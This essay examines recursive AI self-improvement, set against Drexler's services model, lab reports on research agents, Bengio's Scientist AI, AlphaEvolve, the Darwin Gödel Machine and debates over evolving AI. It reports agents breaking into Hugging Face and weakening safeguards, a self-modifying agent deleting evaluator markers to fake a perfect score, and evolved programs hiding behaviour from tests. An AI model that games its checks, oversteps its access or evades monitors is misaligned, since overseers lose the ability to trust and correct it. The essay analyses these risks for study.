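The leading laboratories now hand a growing share of their research to AI systems, so AI is speeding up the development of better AI. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good predicted that a machine more intelligent than any human could design still better machines, and called the result an "intelligence explosion". Later versions of this idea usually feature one AI system that rewrites its own code and gets better at rewriting it, until no human can keep up. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, thinks that recursive improvement doesn't need such a system. AI research consists of many separate tasks, and if AI tools speed up those tasks, the technology can improve faster and faster even if no system modifies itself.

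### General intelligence as a set of services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) calls this alternative "comprehensive AI services". An AI service performs a bounded task, such as translating a letter, with bounded time and resources. Drexler uses translation as an example of a service that could become superhuman and remain safe. A good translator has to know a lot about the world, because a sentence about cricket is hard to translate without having heard of the game. But that knowledge doesn't give a translation system anything further to do after it finishes the letter.

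Developing an AI system also consists of bounded tasks, such as collecting the data, writing the training code, choosing the size of the network, watching the training for faults and testing the result. An AI service can take over any of these tasks without taking over the others. A service that writes code well will help people finish the next data-cleaning service sooner, and cleaner data will then improve the next code-writing service. The human share of the work shrinks towards nothing without any machine having to take charge.

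On this account, general intelligence belongs to the whole set of services. Suppose a hospital wants software that can read a new kind of scan, and no existing service can do it. One service could gather examples, another could train a model on them, and a third could check the model for errors. A set of services that can develop any new service can eventually do any task, even if each service is narrow. The set could also build agents, but Drexler regards them as one product among many "rather than a natural or necessary engine of progress".

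The 2019 report is partly a forecast and partly advice. Drexler argues that a general-purpose agent with its own long-term goals would offer no compelling value, because services could do the same work and give people more places to inspect and correct it. Developers can also separate learning from doing, unlike a child, who learns and acts with the same brain. They can train a model, stop the training, and test a fixed version before anyone uses it.

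Drexler warns that AI services could help people build dangerous agents, give bad actors new abilities, and make products more addictive. He also compares some tendencies of AI systems to tropisms, such as a plant's growth towards light. If a popular service earns money that pays for computers to run more copies of it, it will accumulate resources even though its task is bounded and it has no plan to do so.

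### A model of feedback without agency

A simple model shows when this kind of feedback leads to acceleration. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work it can do on a given number of chips, and let *R* be all the research done so far. Assume that each doubling of *R* produces *r* doublings of *A*. In suitable units, this means that

*A* = *R*ʳ.

Assume also that AI systems do all the research, on a fixed number of chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips do twice as much research in a month.

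To double *A*, the total research must grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the one before. The research also goes twice as fast, so the time per doubling changes by a factor of

2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1).

If *r* is above 1, the factor is below 1 and progress accelerates. Progress slows if *r* is below 1, because the difficulty of finding ideas grows faster than the researchers improve. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

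| *r* | Change from one doubling time to the next | First four doublings (months) | Time to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 12, 10.7, 9.5, 8.5 | 6.3 years |
| 1.0 | none | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 12, 14.3, 17.0, 20.2 | 24.6 years |

At *r* = 1.2 the formula implies infinitely many doublings within about nine years, which is impossible. In reality *r* would fall as good ideas ran out, so a value above 1 implies a burst of progress of unknown length.

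The equations do not include goals, and they apply equally to a thousand services with different owners and to one system that improves itself. So acceleration does not require an agent, nor would it be evidence that no agent was involved.

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* identifies two important simplifications in the model. The model holds the number of chips fixed, which makes it conservative because companies keep buying more. But it also assumes that progress comes only from thinking. If researchers also need experiments, and better software does not greatly reduce the resources those experiments require, the model overstates the case for acceleration.

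The second problem could be large. In Tadepalli's formula, doubling labour alone speeds research up by a factor of only 2^0.55, or 1.46. If better software adds labour but no computation for experiments, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 0.55) times as long as the last, so progress accelerates only if *r* is above about 1.8. At *r* = 1.2, each doubling would take 22% longer.

### Estimates of *r*

Nobody knows whether *r* is above 1. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, ranging from below 1 to above 1. It adds that the data on research inputs and their results are poor.

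Researchers estimate *r* by dividing the number of times efficiency doubles in a year by the number of times cumulative research doubles in the same year. Estimates of the yearly efficiency gain for language models range from about twofold to 60-fold, or from about one doubling to almost six, so this disagreement alone changes *r* by a factor of nearly six. The estimate also depends on how research is counted, and it is hard to separate the effect of new ideas from that of growing computation.

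*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* takes 1.2 as its central value, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. One of its scenarios ends with AI researchers that each think 120 times as fast as a human. The paper calls its model "extremely basic" and expresses little confidence in the specific numbers. That caution is warranted, because the lower end of the range implies a rapid slowdown and the upper end an explosion. Controlled experiments would help more than further curve-fitting. For example, a laboratory could give similar research teams different amounts of computation and measure how much less the teams with less computation discover.

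If the value were below 1, software progress on existing chips could not sustain its own acceleration, so the pace of improvement would depend on factories, power stations and investors. AI could still improve through new chips and new investment, which the model leaves out.

### Why tools might lose to agents

The main objection to Drexler's forecast predates it. In 2012 Karnofsky suggested that AI developers could build tools instead of agents. Google Maps, for example, calculates and displays a route but leaves the driving to the user. The independent writer Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that tools would lose to agents for two reasons.

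A company that sets out to build the best possible tool may end up building an agent, for two reasons. First, a tool that only gives advice has to wait for a person to read the advice and act on it, which is slow and expensive. A program that controls a data centre's cooling can adjust the pumps every few seconds, but only if nobody has to approve each change. Second, systems that can act become more intelligent. A system that chooses its own training examples, decides which experiment to run next, and thinks longer about hard problems will learn more from the same computation than one that passively receives data.

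Drexler accepts that services will act and that some will be agents, but denies that they need open-ended goals. A system can explore, plan and make thousands of choices within a task that has a fixed end date. He also distinguishes tactical decisions from strategic ones. A drone has to avoid a tree in a fraction of a second, so a human pilot may be too slow. Deciding to start a military campaign takes weeks, so people can stay in charge and take advice from AI without adding much delay. Competition therefore gives an organisation little reason to hand its strategy over to AI.

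That answers the economic argument better for today's organisations than for future ones. If a company's competitors, suppliers and customers operate at the speed of AI, a decision that now takes weeks may have to be made in minutes. People might also hand strategy over to AI because it makes better decisions, even when there is time to ask a human.

Two early critics of the report doubted that narrow services would remain competitive. One of them, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who published a summary of the report in January 2019, found much of the account plausible but expected more integrated systems to be more efficient in the long run. In machine translation, a single network trained on whole sentences had already replaced separate components for vocabulary, word order and grammar. Drexler answers that a company can train each service as a single network and still combine many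 of them, because most valuable work consists of different tasks that call for different skills.

Richard Ngo, another early critic, explained in *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020) why some jobs may need a general system. A company can train a model to recognise faces on millions of labelled examples. It can't train a model to be a chief executive this way, because important decisions take years to play out and every company is different. A system that can do the job will probably have learned general skills on other tasks and then applied them, as human executives do.

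In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, an essay from around the start of 2026, Drexler suggests dividing the executive's job into parts. Several AI systems would propose competing plans, others would criticise them, and people would choose between them. Separate systems would then carry out the chosen plan in stages, each with its own budget and deadline, while monitors reported problems. Large human projects already work like this. The Moon landings, for example, succeeded although nobody involved understood the whole spacecraft.

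This is a reasonable answer to the claim that only one integrated agent could run a company. It does not answer Ngo's point about training, because the systems that propose and criticise the plans would need broad knowledge and judgement, which would make them general systems even though their roles are bounded.

Later developments favoured the critics on this question. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years after the report, says that the report neglected foundation models, which developers train once on very broad data and then adapt to many uses. The report had left the impression that companies would train a new model from scratch for each task. Drexler partly changed his position after the release of GPT-4 in 2023. He wrote that language models suggested general agents were more directly accessible than previously thought, and that people would probably build them,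 though he still saw no persuasive argument that they were better than a well-organised set of task-focused systems. Even *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide, says that one of the questions Drexler leaves open is when people would want agents anyway.

### What the laboratories report

People wanted agents quite soon. OpenAI released its coding agent Codex to the public in 2025, and for the first few months the company's own staff still mostly used ChatGPT for work. By June 2026, OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) described a shift from short conversations to long tasks that people delegate to agents, which work alone for minutes or hours, use other software, and try again when something fails.

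Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how much agents contribute to building AI. According to its *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code regardless of their value. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 research staff was that AI had roughly quadrupled their output, which the company also thinks is somewhat too high.

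Tests with a fixed goal show the largest gains. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to speed up the code without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The test is useful for comparing models, but the results don't mean that Anthropic can train its large models 52 times as fast. The speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code was, and experts have already spent years removing waste from the code that matters most.

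In another experiment, Claude agents carried out a whole research project on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, a problem in AI safety. A score of 0% meant that the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant that it did as well as it would after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 in computation. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the solution did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

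Choosing what to do next is harder to automate. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked it for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the suggestion was better than what the researcher did. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. But on 127 occasions when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20%. The models have improved, but people who know when to trust their own judgement would still beat them most of the time.

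OpenAI's figures are similar. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work, whereas before June the agents had done less total work than the humans. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. People still set the priorities, judged the results, and decided which systems to scale up or release.

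OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) updated the figures in November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October agents completed, without human help, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Between August and mid-October, the success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI warned that part of the rise may come from researchers changing which tasks they give to agents.

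Researchers value the agents. Asked hypothetically, the median OpenAI researcher was willing to give up 30% of the team's computation or 40% of its staff to keep them. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, though this figure had risen partly because of a shift to more expensive models. METR's evaluators may soon find these changes harder to follow. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

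### How well the forecast has held up

Drexler was largely right about how AI would speed up AI research. *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* traces the process back to tools that nobody would call intelligent. Researchers once had to work out the calculus for training each new type of network by hand. Software such as Theano automated this, which let many more people enter the field and try more designs. Newer tools choose training settings, write fast code for particular chips, and search for better network designs. Each tool saves researchers a little work, and the gains compound. No single system in this account rewrites itself. OpenAI's figures show high success on some tasks and low success on others, which fits the idea that automation arrives one task at a time.

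The forecast was less accurate about the kind of system that would do the work. At Anthropic and OpenAI, copies of a few very general models work as agents that write the code, run the experiments and analyse the results. In *AI Prospects*, the site that carries these later essays, Drexler fits this into the services model by remarking that "even being a generalist becomes a specialized role". This is partly right, since a coding agent with a four-hour task and a limited budget is an AI service by his definition, and the laboratory that runs thousands of them has no single AI in charge. But the services now have goals during their tasks, and the same model fills many roles at once, so a fault in that model can appear in all of them.

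Human work still limits the pace. Computer scientists use Amdahl's law to calculate how much faster a whole job becomes when only part of it speeds up. If a share *f* of the work becomes *s* times as fast, the overall speed-up is

1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

If AI makes 90% of research ten times as fast, research as a whole goes about 5.3 times as fast. Even if that 90% took no time, the whole would go only 10 times as fast. Anthropic already has this problem, because its engineers can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it. The company now has Claude review every proposed change as well, which removes one human bottleneck but relies more on Claude to check its own work.

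Anthropic thinks AI will probably do most of the research while people still choose its direction, but that AI systems may also become able to design and train their successors without help. Even then, a model that trains its successor has not modified itself, since the successor is a new system that may work quite differently. Drexler asks of "self-improvement" in the *Framework* essay, "where is the self?" The distinction would matter less if the model had goals of its own and could pass them on. Anthropic worries that today's rare cases of misaligned behaviour could become more frequent and harder to understand as models build further models, until people lose control. This could happen gradually, through errors that no model intended, or because one generation deliberately shaped the next.

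A research process with many parts is also harder to slow down than one system. In July 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In August it restricted its Astra models further because of their hacking ability. OpenAI reports that over the next week, computation for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the workloads it analysed. Researchers found other uses for the chips, so other models made up for about 85% of that drop and total computation hardly changed. A company's managers can still stop all of its research, but restricting one dangerous model mostly changes what the research is about.

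### Safety from structure

Drexler's safety proposal relies more on how people arrange AI systems than on the character of any one system. A bank guards against dishonest employees by having one person request a payment, another approve it, and auditors check both. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* applies the same principle to AI, with separate systems to plan, criticise, act and monitor. Drexler argues that systems with bounded tasks gain little from extra power, since an assignment to finish on time and within budget rewards using fewer resources. Collusion would also be difficult, because the systems would differ from one another, communicate only through limited channels, and compete to expose each other's mistakes.

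The Hugging Face attack is a warning about how easily this can fail, because the agents had been assigned a bounded task, an evaluation of their hacking skills. EconoTimes also reports that two of OpenAI's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. Neither case refutes Drexler's design, because agents built on similar models and working in the same role are not the diverse and mutually suspicious systems he describes. But his design is more expensive than running many copies of the best model with wide permissions, and the companies that most need separate roles are also under the most pressure to skip them.

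Drexler's comparison with biology has a similar weakness. The *Framework* essay argues that self-preservation is not basic to AI as it is to animals, because animals evolved to survive whereas developers train AI systems to perform tasks. That seems right about training, but users and companies then choose which systems to keep and copy, and this selection can favour traits that nobody trained for. For example, a companion chatbot will last longer if its users protest when the company tries to retire it.

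### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, one of the inventors of the attention mechanism, wants to go further and build powerful AI without any agency. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains the world and answers questions about it but does not act in it. In June 2025 Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the idea.

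The proposal divides agency into intelligence, goals, and the means to affect the world. A Scientist AI would have plenty of intelligence and as little as possible of the other two. Bengio considers today's language models a poor starting point because they are trained to imitate people, who have goals, and then to please people or complete tasks. A Scientist AI would instead treat human writing as evidence to explain. If a company's leaflet calls a drug safe, the system would record that the company made this claim and consider, as possible explanations, both that the drug is safe and that the company wants to sell it.

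The system has two parts. One proposes theories that could explain the available data and judges how probable each of them is. The other uses those theories to answer questions. To find the probability of an answer, it averages over the theories:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(answer | question, theory),

where the sum covers all the theories under consideration. The averaging makes the system cautious when the evidence does not settle which theory is true.

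This caution is useful in a guardrail, which checks an agent's proposed actions before the agent carries them out. Suppose an agent wants to change the settings of a water treatment plant. The change has a 0.1% chance of causing serious harm according to a theory with a probability of 90%, and a 30% chance according to a rival theory with a probability of 10%. The weighted average is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 30%, or about 3.1%. If the operators have set a limit of 1%, the guardrail blocks the change. A system that relied only on the most probable theory would have allowed it.

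No computer can consider every possible theory, so a neural network would have to approximate the sum. Bengio and colleagues argue that more computation would bring the approximation closer to the correct probabilities, making a more powerful Scientist AI safer and more useful. More power can instead help an agent find loopholes in its instructions. The safety advantage depends on whether training produces a system that aims only at accuracy, which developers can't confirm just by checking its answers to questions they already understand.

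Even an accurate answer can affect the world. If people trust a forecast that a bank will fail, they may withdraw their money and cause the failure. A system rewarded in training for accurate forecasts could in principle learn to make predictions that cause their own outcomes. One remedy is to train it to predict what would happen if nobody read its answer, though such predictions will be less useful to a bank that wants to know what will happen after it publishes them.

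It would also be easy to turn a Scientist AI into an agent. Someone could write a short program that repeatedly queries it for the action most likely to achieve a goal, carries out that action, and reports the result back. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this danger, so the plan needs controls on who can use the system and how. Drexler's services pose a similar risk because they could also supply everything a person needs to build an agent.

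Branwen's economic argument applies here too, because a company that wants software written will prefer a system that writes it to one that estimates whether the code would work. Bengio's guardrail doesn't compete directly with agents, since companies can run the two together, but it would have to be fast and accurate enough for them to keep it switched on. It would have to check every action of an agent that might take thousands an hour, and each false alarm would give the company a reason to raise the limit.

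## AI systems that evolve, in the laboratory and in the open

Some AI tools that speed up AI research use selection to improve computer programs. They produce many variants of a program, score them, and make the next variants from the best ones. People choose the scoring criteria, much as a farmer chooses which cows may breed. This method has already improved the chips and training code that AI depends on. Selection would be more dangerous if nobody controlled the copying, and researchers disagree about how close that is.

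### AlphaEvolve

Researchers have been evolving computer programs since the 1960s. For most of that time they varied the programs at random, and a random change to a working program usually breaks it. A language model trained on large amounts of code proposes changes that are much more likely to work. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system that uses the company's Gemini models to vary programs.

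The user supplies a description of the problem, a first program that solves it badly, and an evaluator, which is a piece of code that runs any candidate program and gives it a score. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

1. It picks some of the better programs from its database and puts them in a prompt.
2. Language models propose changes to the code. A fast model supplies many ideas, and a slower, more capable one supplies fewer but better ones.
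3. The evaluator runs each new program and scores it.
4. Correct programs with high scores go into the database.

A search that kept only the single best program could easily get stuck, like the simulated eyes that stopped improving at the pinhole stage. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) mentions two ways to preserve variety. Several populations can evolve separately. The system can also keep the best program of each type, such as the best short one and the best long one, even if one scores higher than the other.

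One result concerns matrix multiplication, the arithmetic that neural networks do most. The ordinary way to multiply two four-by-four grids of numbers takes 64 multiplications, and a method Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48 and also works for complex numbers. Over 15 successive changes, it evolved a better program for searching for such methods, and that program found this one. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%.

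Google has also used AlphaEvolve on its own computers. A new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. Another change made an important calculation in Gemini's training 23% faster and cut total training time by 1%, so that calculation must originally have taken up only about 5% of the training time. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool for designing the company's next AI chips, and that one of its circuit designs was going into them. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models.

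So Gemini models have helped make training Gemini models cheaper, which is recursive improvement by selection. The measured effect is small. At the sixfold yearly saving that Ho and colleagues estimated for AI methods in general, the field saves another 1% about every two days. Although 0.7% of Google's computers is worth a lot of money, AlphaEvolve would need to make many such discoveries to change the pace of AI research by itself.

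People also do more of the work than the four steps suggest. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts use AlphaEvolve, found that they spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. AlphaEvolve is very good at finding weaknesses in the evaluator, which *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) calls the "fitness function". The mathematician Terence Tao has described asking for a set of points in which certain distances were equal. The first evaluator allowed for tiny rounding errors, so AlphaEvolve put many of the points so close together that the evaluator counted the distances between them as equal. A mathematician notices this at once, but a similar mistake would be harder to spot if the goal were a helpful assistant.

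The method is also available outside Google. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system of the same kind that matches or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

AlphaEvolve improves programs that other people will use, while the Darwin Gödel Machine applies the same approach to the agents that write the code. Its name refers to the Gödel machine, a program Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003 that would rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite would help. Because such proofs are practically impossible to find for most real software, *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), by Jenny Zhang and others, replaces proof with testing.

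Each agent consists of a language model and the code around it, which includes instructions for tackling a problem and tools for reading and editing files. Only the code evolves, while the model stays the same. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents. The parent analyses a record of its failures and changes its own code to produce a new agent. The system gives the new agent a programming test and adds it to the archive if it still runs and can still edit code. Agents with low scores stay in the archive too, because one of them may have better descendants than the current leader does.

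After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems on SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software, compared with 20% for the original agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had learned, for example, to view part of a file instead of all of it, and to try several solutions and choose the best. Versions of the experiment without the archive, or without self-modification, did worse.

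The evaluator was also vulnerable. In a separate experiment, the researchers tried to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the evaluator used to detect false claims, despite instructions to leave them alone. The researchers found out because they had a record of every change. Selection would have kept that agent whether or not it intended to deceive anyone.

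An agent in this system can rewrite itself, but not the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. Of the system's 2026 successors, Hyperagents, also by Zhang and others, goes furthest. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents also makes the procedure for modifying agents editable, which improved performance in several domains. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) uses the term "agent-directed evolution" for evolution in which the agents control where the search effort goes. This has no close equivalent in nature, since a bacterium can't choose which of its genes to change next.

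*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses parents by judging each agent's whole line of descendants. An agent's own score can be a poor guide to how well its descendants will do. Dairy farmers similarly choose a bull by the milk yield of its daughters.

### Hendrycks's argument that competition favours selfish AI

People wrote the test in all these systems. Dan Hendrycks, director of the non-profit Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that people will have much less control over selection outside the laboratory. His premises are that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour.

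He supports the first premise with the same three conditions that apply to bacteria. AI agents will vary, because users adapt them to different jobs. New agents will resemble old ones, because developers reuse code, data and designs. Some will spread further than others, because they work better or cost less. An agent doesn't have to reproduce for this to happen. Google's Chrome browser was so successful that its rivals copied its features, while Internet Explorer died out.

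"Selfish" in the second premise means behaviour that helps a variant spread, often at the expense of others. It doesn't require bad intentions. A male lion that takes over a pride often kills the cubs of earlier males, which makes their mothers ready to mate sooner. A gene for kindness to all cubs would lose out to the genes of males that do this.

Hendrycks imagines one company that tells its AI agent never to break the law, and another that tells its agent not to risk getting caught unless the fine would be less than the profit. The second agent has all the first agent's options and more, so it will generally earn more. Competitors then copy it or lose business. Competition also rewards companies that stop paying people to check an agent's decisions after months without a mistake. Agents that have become essential to a power grid or a bank will be harder to switch off. Eventually, AI systems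 may design the next generation of AI.

This could happen quickly because generations can be very short. A variant with a 1% advantage would take about 35,000 years to spread through the human population, but only two months in software that produces a new version every hour.

Animals sometimes cooperate, mainly with relatives, who share their genes, or with partners who can help them in return. Hendrycks thinks neither mechanism will protect people for long, because AI systems are not related to us and will gain little from our help once they can do everything better than we can.

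The first premise is true but weak, since poodle breeding also meets the three conditions. The second depends on what the environment rewards. An agent with fewer scruples has more options, but a company may lose more from a fraud conviction than it gained from the fraud, and customers have good reason to avoid an agent that might cheat them. Hendrycks also uses "selfish" broadly. He says an AI system that puts someone out of work by taking over a task is often behaving selfishly, regardless of intent. AI that is selfish in that sense is almost certain to spread, but that doesn't imply his conclusion that the most influential systems will have no motivation to cooperate with humans. His argument is strongest where breaking a rule brings a large gain and is hard to detect.

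### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). They define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve, and they distinguish two scenarios. In the breeder scenario, humans set the criteria for selection and control reproduction. In the ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine belong to the breeder scenario, though Müller and colleagues think the Darwin Gödel Machine is moving towards the ecosystem scenario.

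Their best evidence about ecosystems comes from Tierra, a simulation that the biologist Tom Ray built around 1990. It contained small programs that copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time. Nobody scored them, so a program succeeded by leaving copies. The original program had 80 instructions. Parasites with 45 instructions soon evolved, which had no copying code and used their neighbours' instead. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes how hosts then evolved resistance to the parasites, hyperparasites evolved to exploit them, and cooperative programs emerged, which cheats then invaded.

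Ray wrote the first self-copying program himself, but this may be unnecessary. Richards (2026), in *Co-evolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, started with random 32-byte programs that could interact in pairs. Programs that calculated a polynomial correctly interacted more often. Self-copying programs arose by chance and evolved to calculate the polynomial as well. When Richards penalised computation, some evolved to behave differently in the polynomial test, simply because this saved computation. They stopped early during the test but kept running when they met another program, so that they could copy themselves.

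Müller and colleagues draw two lessons about control. The first is that imperfect control selects for whatever evades it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose 100 of a million unwanted copies of a program have a change that hides them from a scanner. If the scanner deletes 99.9% of the visible copies, about 1,000 of those remain, along with all 100 hidden ones. The hidden share rises from 0.01% to 9% after this scan, and to 99% after a second.

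The computer scientist Charles Ofria ran into this problem with Avida, another world of self-copying programs. To stop the programs from evolving faster reproduction, Ofria tested each mutant in isolation and removed any that reproduced faster than its parent, but reproduction kept speeding up. Although the programs were far too simple to know that anyone was testing them, they had evolved to recognise the test's inputs and stop reproducing there. Ofria then made the test's inputs resemble the ordinary ones. In response, the programs evolved so that they randomly varied whether they did the tasks that sped up their reproduction, which let some of them pass the test and reproduce faster afterwards.

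The second lesson is that the danger depends partly on which trait is selected. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, compares AI with livestock. Breeding cows for more milk does not make them better at opening gates, but AI developers select for intelligence, which may make a system better at deceiving people and escaping their control. A system also does not need human-level intelligence to be dangerous. The rabies virus has no intelligence, yet it changes the behaviour of mammals in ways that help it spread.

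AI could also evolve faster than organisms because it can inherit improvements that its predecessors learned. Biologists call this Lamarckian inheritance, after Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who believed that animals pass on abilities they acquire during their lives. Animals mostly don't, but a developer can copy what a model has learned into the next model, or combine the changes from two models in a third.

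### The reply that AI is domesticated

The philosophers Friederich and Boudry (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, had already answered Hendrycks by comparing AI to domestic animals. They accept that AI evolves in the minimal sense, but argue that evolution becomes less Darwinian the more that intelligent planners direct it. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* counts an animal as domesticated if humans control its reproduction. By this test, dogs are domesticated, but house cats are only partly so, because many choose their own mates. Developers decide which AI systems to copy, and most of their customers want obedient and helpful ones. On this view, selection in a competitive market need not favour selfishness.

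Boudry applies the same test to the Darwin Gödel Machine in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*. Its agents modify themselves, but their chance of becoming parents depends mainly on coding tests that humans chose, and none reproduces outside the experiment. That seems right. Even Hyperagents, whose agents can rewrite more of the process, runs on computers that its researchers can switch off.

Müller and colleagues object that this assumes a single breeder. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose internal numbers are public, and then alter it and pass it on. A company may select for docility, but a social media platform may select for engagement and a criminal for the ability to get past filters. Boudry replies that domestication has usually worked this way, as when thousands of medieval farmers bred different crops without a central plan. On this view, a model bred for crime is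 as dangerous as its breeder intends, just as cigarettes are addictive because tobacco companies wanted to sell more of them.

This shows that selection by many people isn't blind, but people can still get traits they didn't choose. Breeders who wanted bulldogs with flat faces also produced dogs that struggle to breathe. A company that keeps whichever chatbot holds users' attention longest may end up with one that flatters them or discourages them from seeing friends, even if no employee asked for that. People who control what gets copied have the least control over the resulting traits when they select by a proxy for what they want.

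Boudry points out that chess computers, which programmers have selected for playing strength for decades, now play far better than any human but are no harder to control. The example shows that ability in one domain brings no desire for power, but it is less reassuring about agents that write software. A chess program can only choose moves, whereas the skills that make an agent good at repairing a computer system also help it break into one.

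Animal breeders have selected for controllability, because a bull that attacks the farmer is unlikely to father many calves. In an experiment begun in the Soviet Union in 1959, Dmitry Belyaev bred only the tamest silver foxes in each generation, and by the tenth generation 18% of the pups eagerly sought human contact. So people can breed for docility if they measure it directly. But unlike a fox, an AI agent may be able to detect what the experimenter is measuring, since the output of newer models often mentions that they are being tested.

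Boudry also argues that AI companies select against deception, because they retrain any model they catch deceiving people. But this only works against deception that the companies detect. When Ofria removed every program that visibly reproduced too fast, the programs that remained were the ones that hid how fast they reproduced.

### The exchange in PNAS

Boudry made these objections in a letter to PNAS, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered in July with *Reply to Boudry*. They begin with the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They think regulators should act on the worst outcomes that experts consider possible, because the possible outcomes include the collapse of human society.

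Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that precaution can also do harm. Opposition to nuclear power led to more deaths from air pollution, and opposition to Golden Rice, a genetically modified crop, left children with a vitamin deficiency that can cause blindness. He accepts that a narrower principle might apply to catastrophes. Such a principle seems better here, because a rule that always follows the most pessimistic expert would forbid most new technologies. The narrower principle would easily justify a ban on releasing self-copying agents, since that ban would prevent very little that anyone needs, but a ban on systems like AlphaEvolve would be much harder to justify.

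The most important argument in the reply is that breeders of complex AI systems can observe only what the systems do, not the mechanisms that produce it, and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. If a system passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence only that it fails less than about 3 times in 10,000. If copies of it then carry out a million actions a day, they could still fail about 300 times a day. The true figure may be zero, but the tests can't establish that. The calculation also assumes that the system behaves the same way in use as in the tests, which Ofria's programs did not.

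Boudry answers that this was true of all breeding until recently. People bred dogs for thousands of years without knowing about genes. But each dog is a separate animal, and one that turns vicious can bite only the people near it, whereas millions of copies of one AI model can share a fault and meet the situation that triggers it on the same day.

They disagree most about deception. Müller and colleagues argue that a system that can deceive people gains leverage over them, which could help it acquire further abilities, including the ability to reproduce with inherited variations. Boudry thinks that a language model only appears to deceive. A moth's genes benefit when its wing pattern fools birds, because it leaves more offspring, but he says a language model's future spread does not depend on whether it fools anyone.

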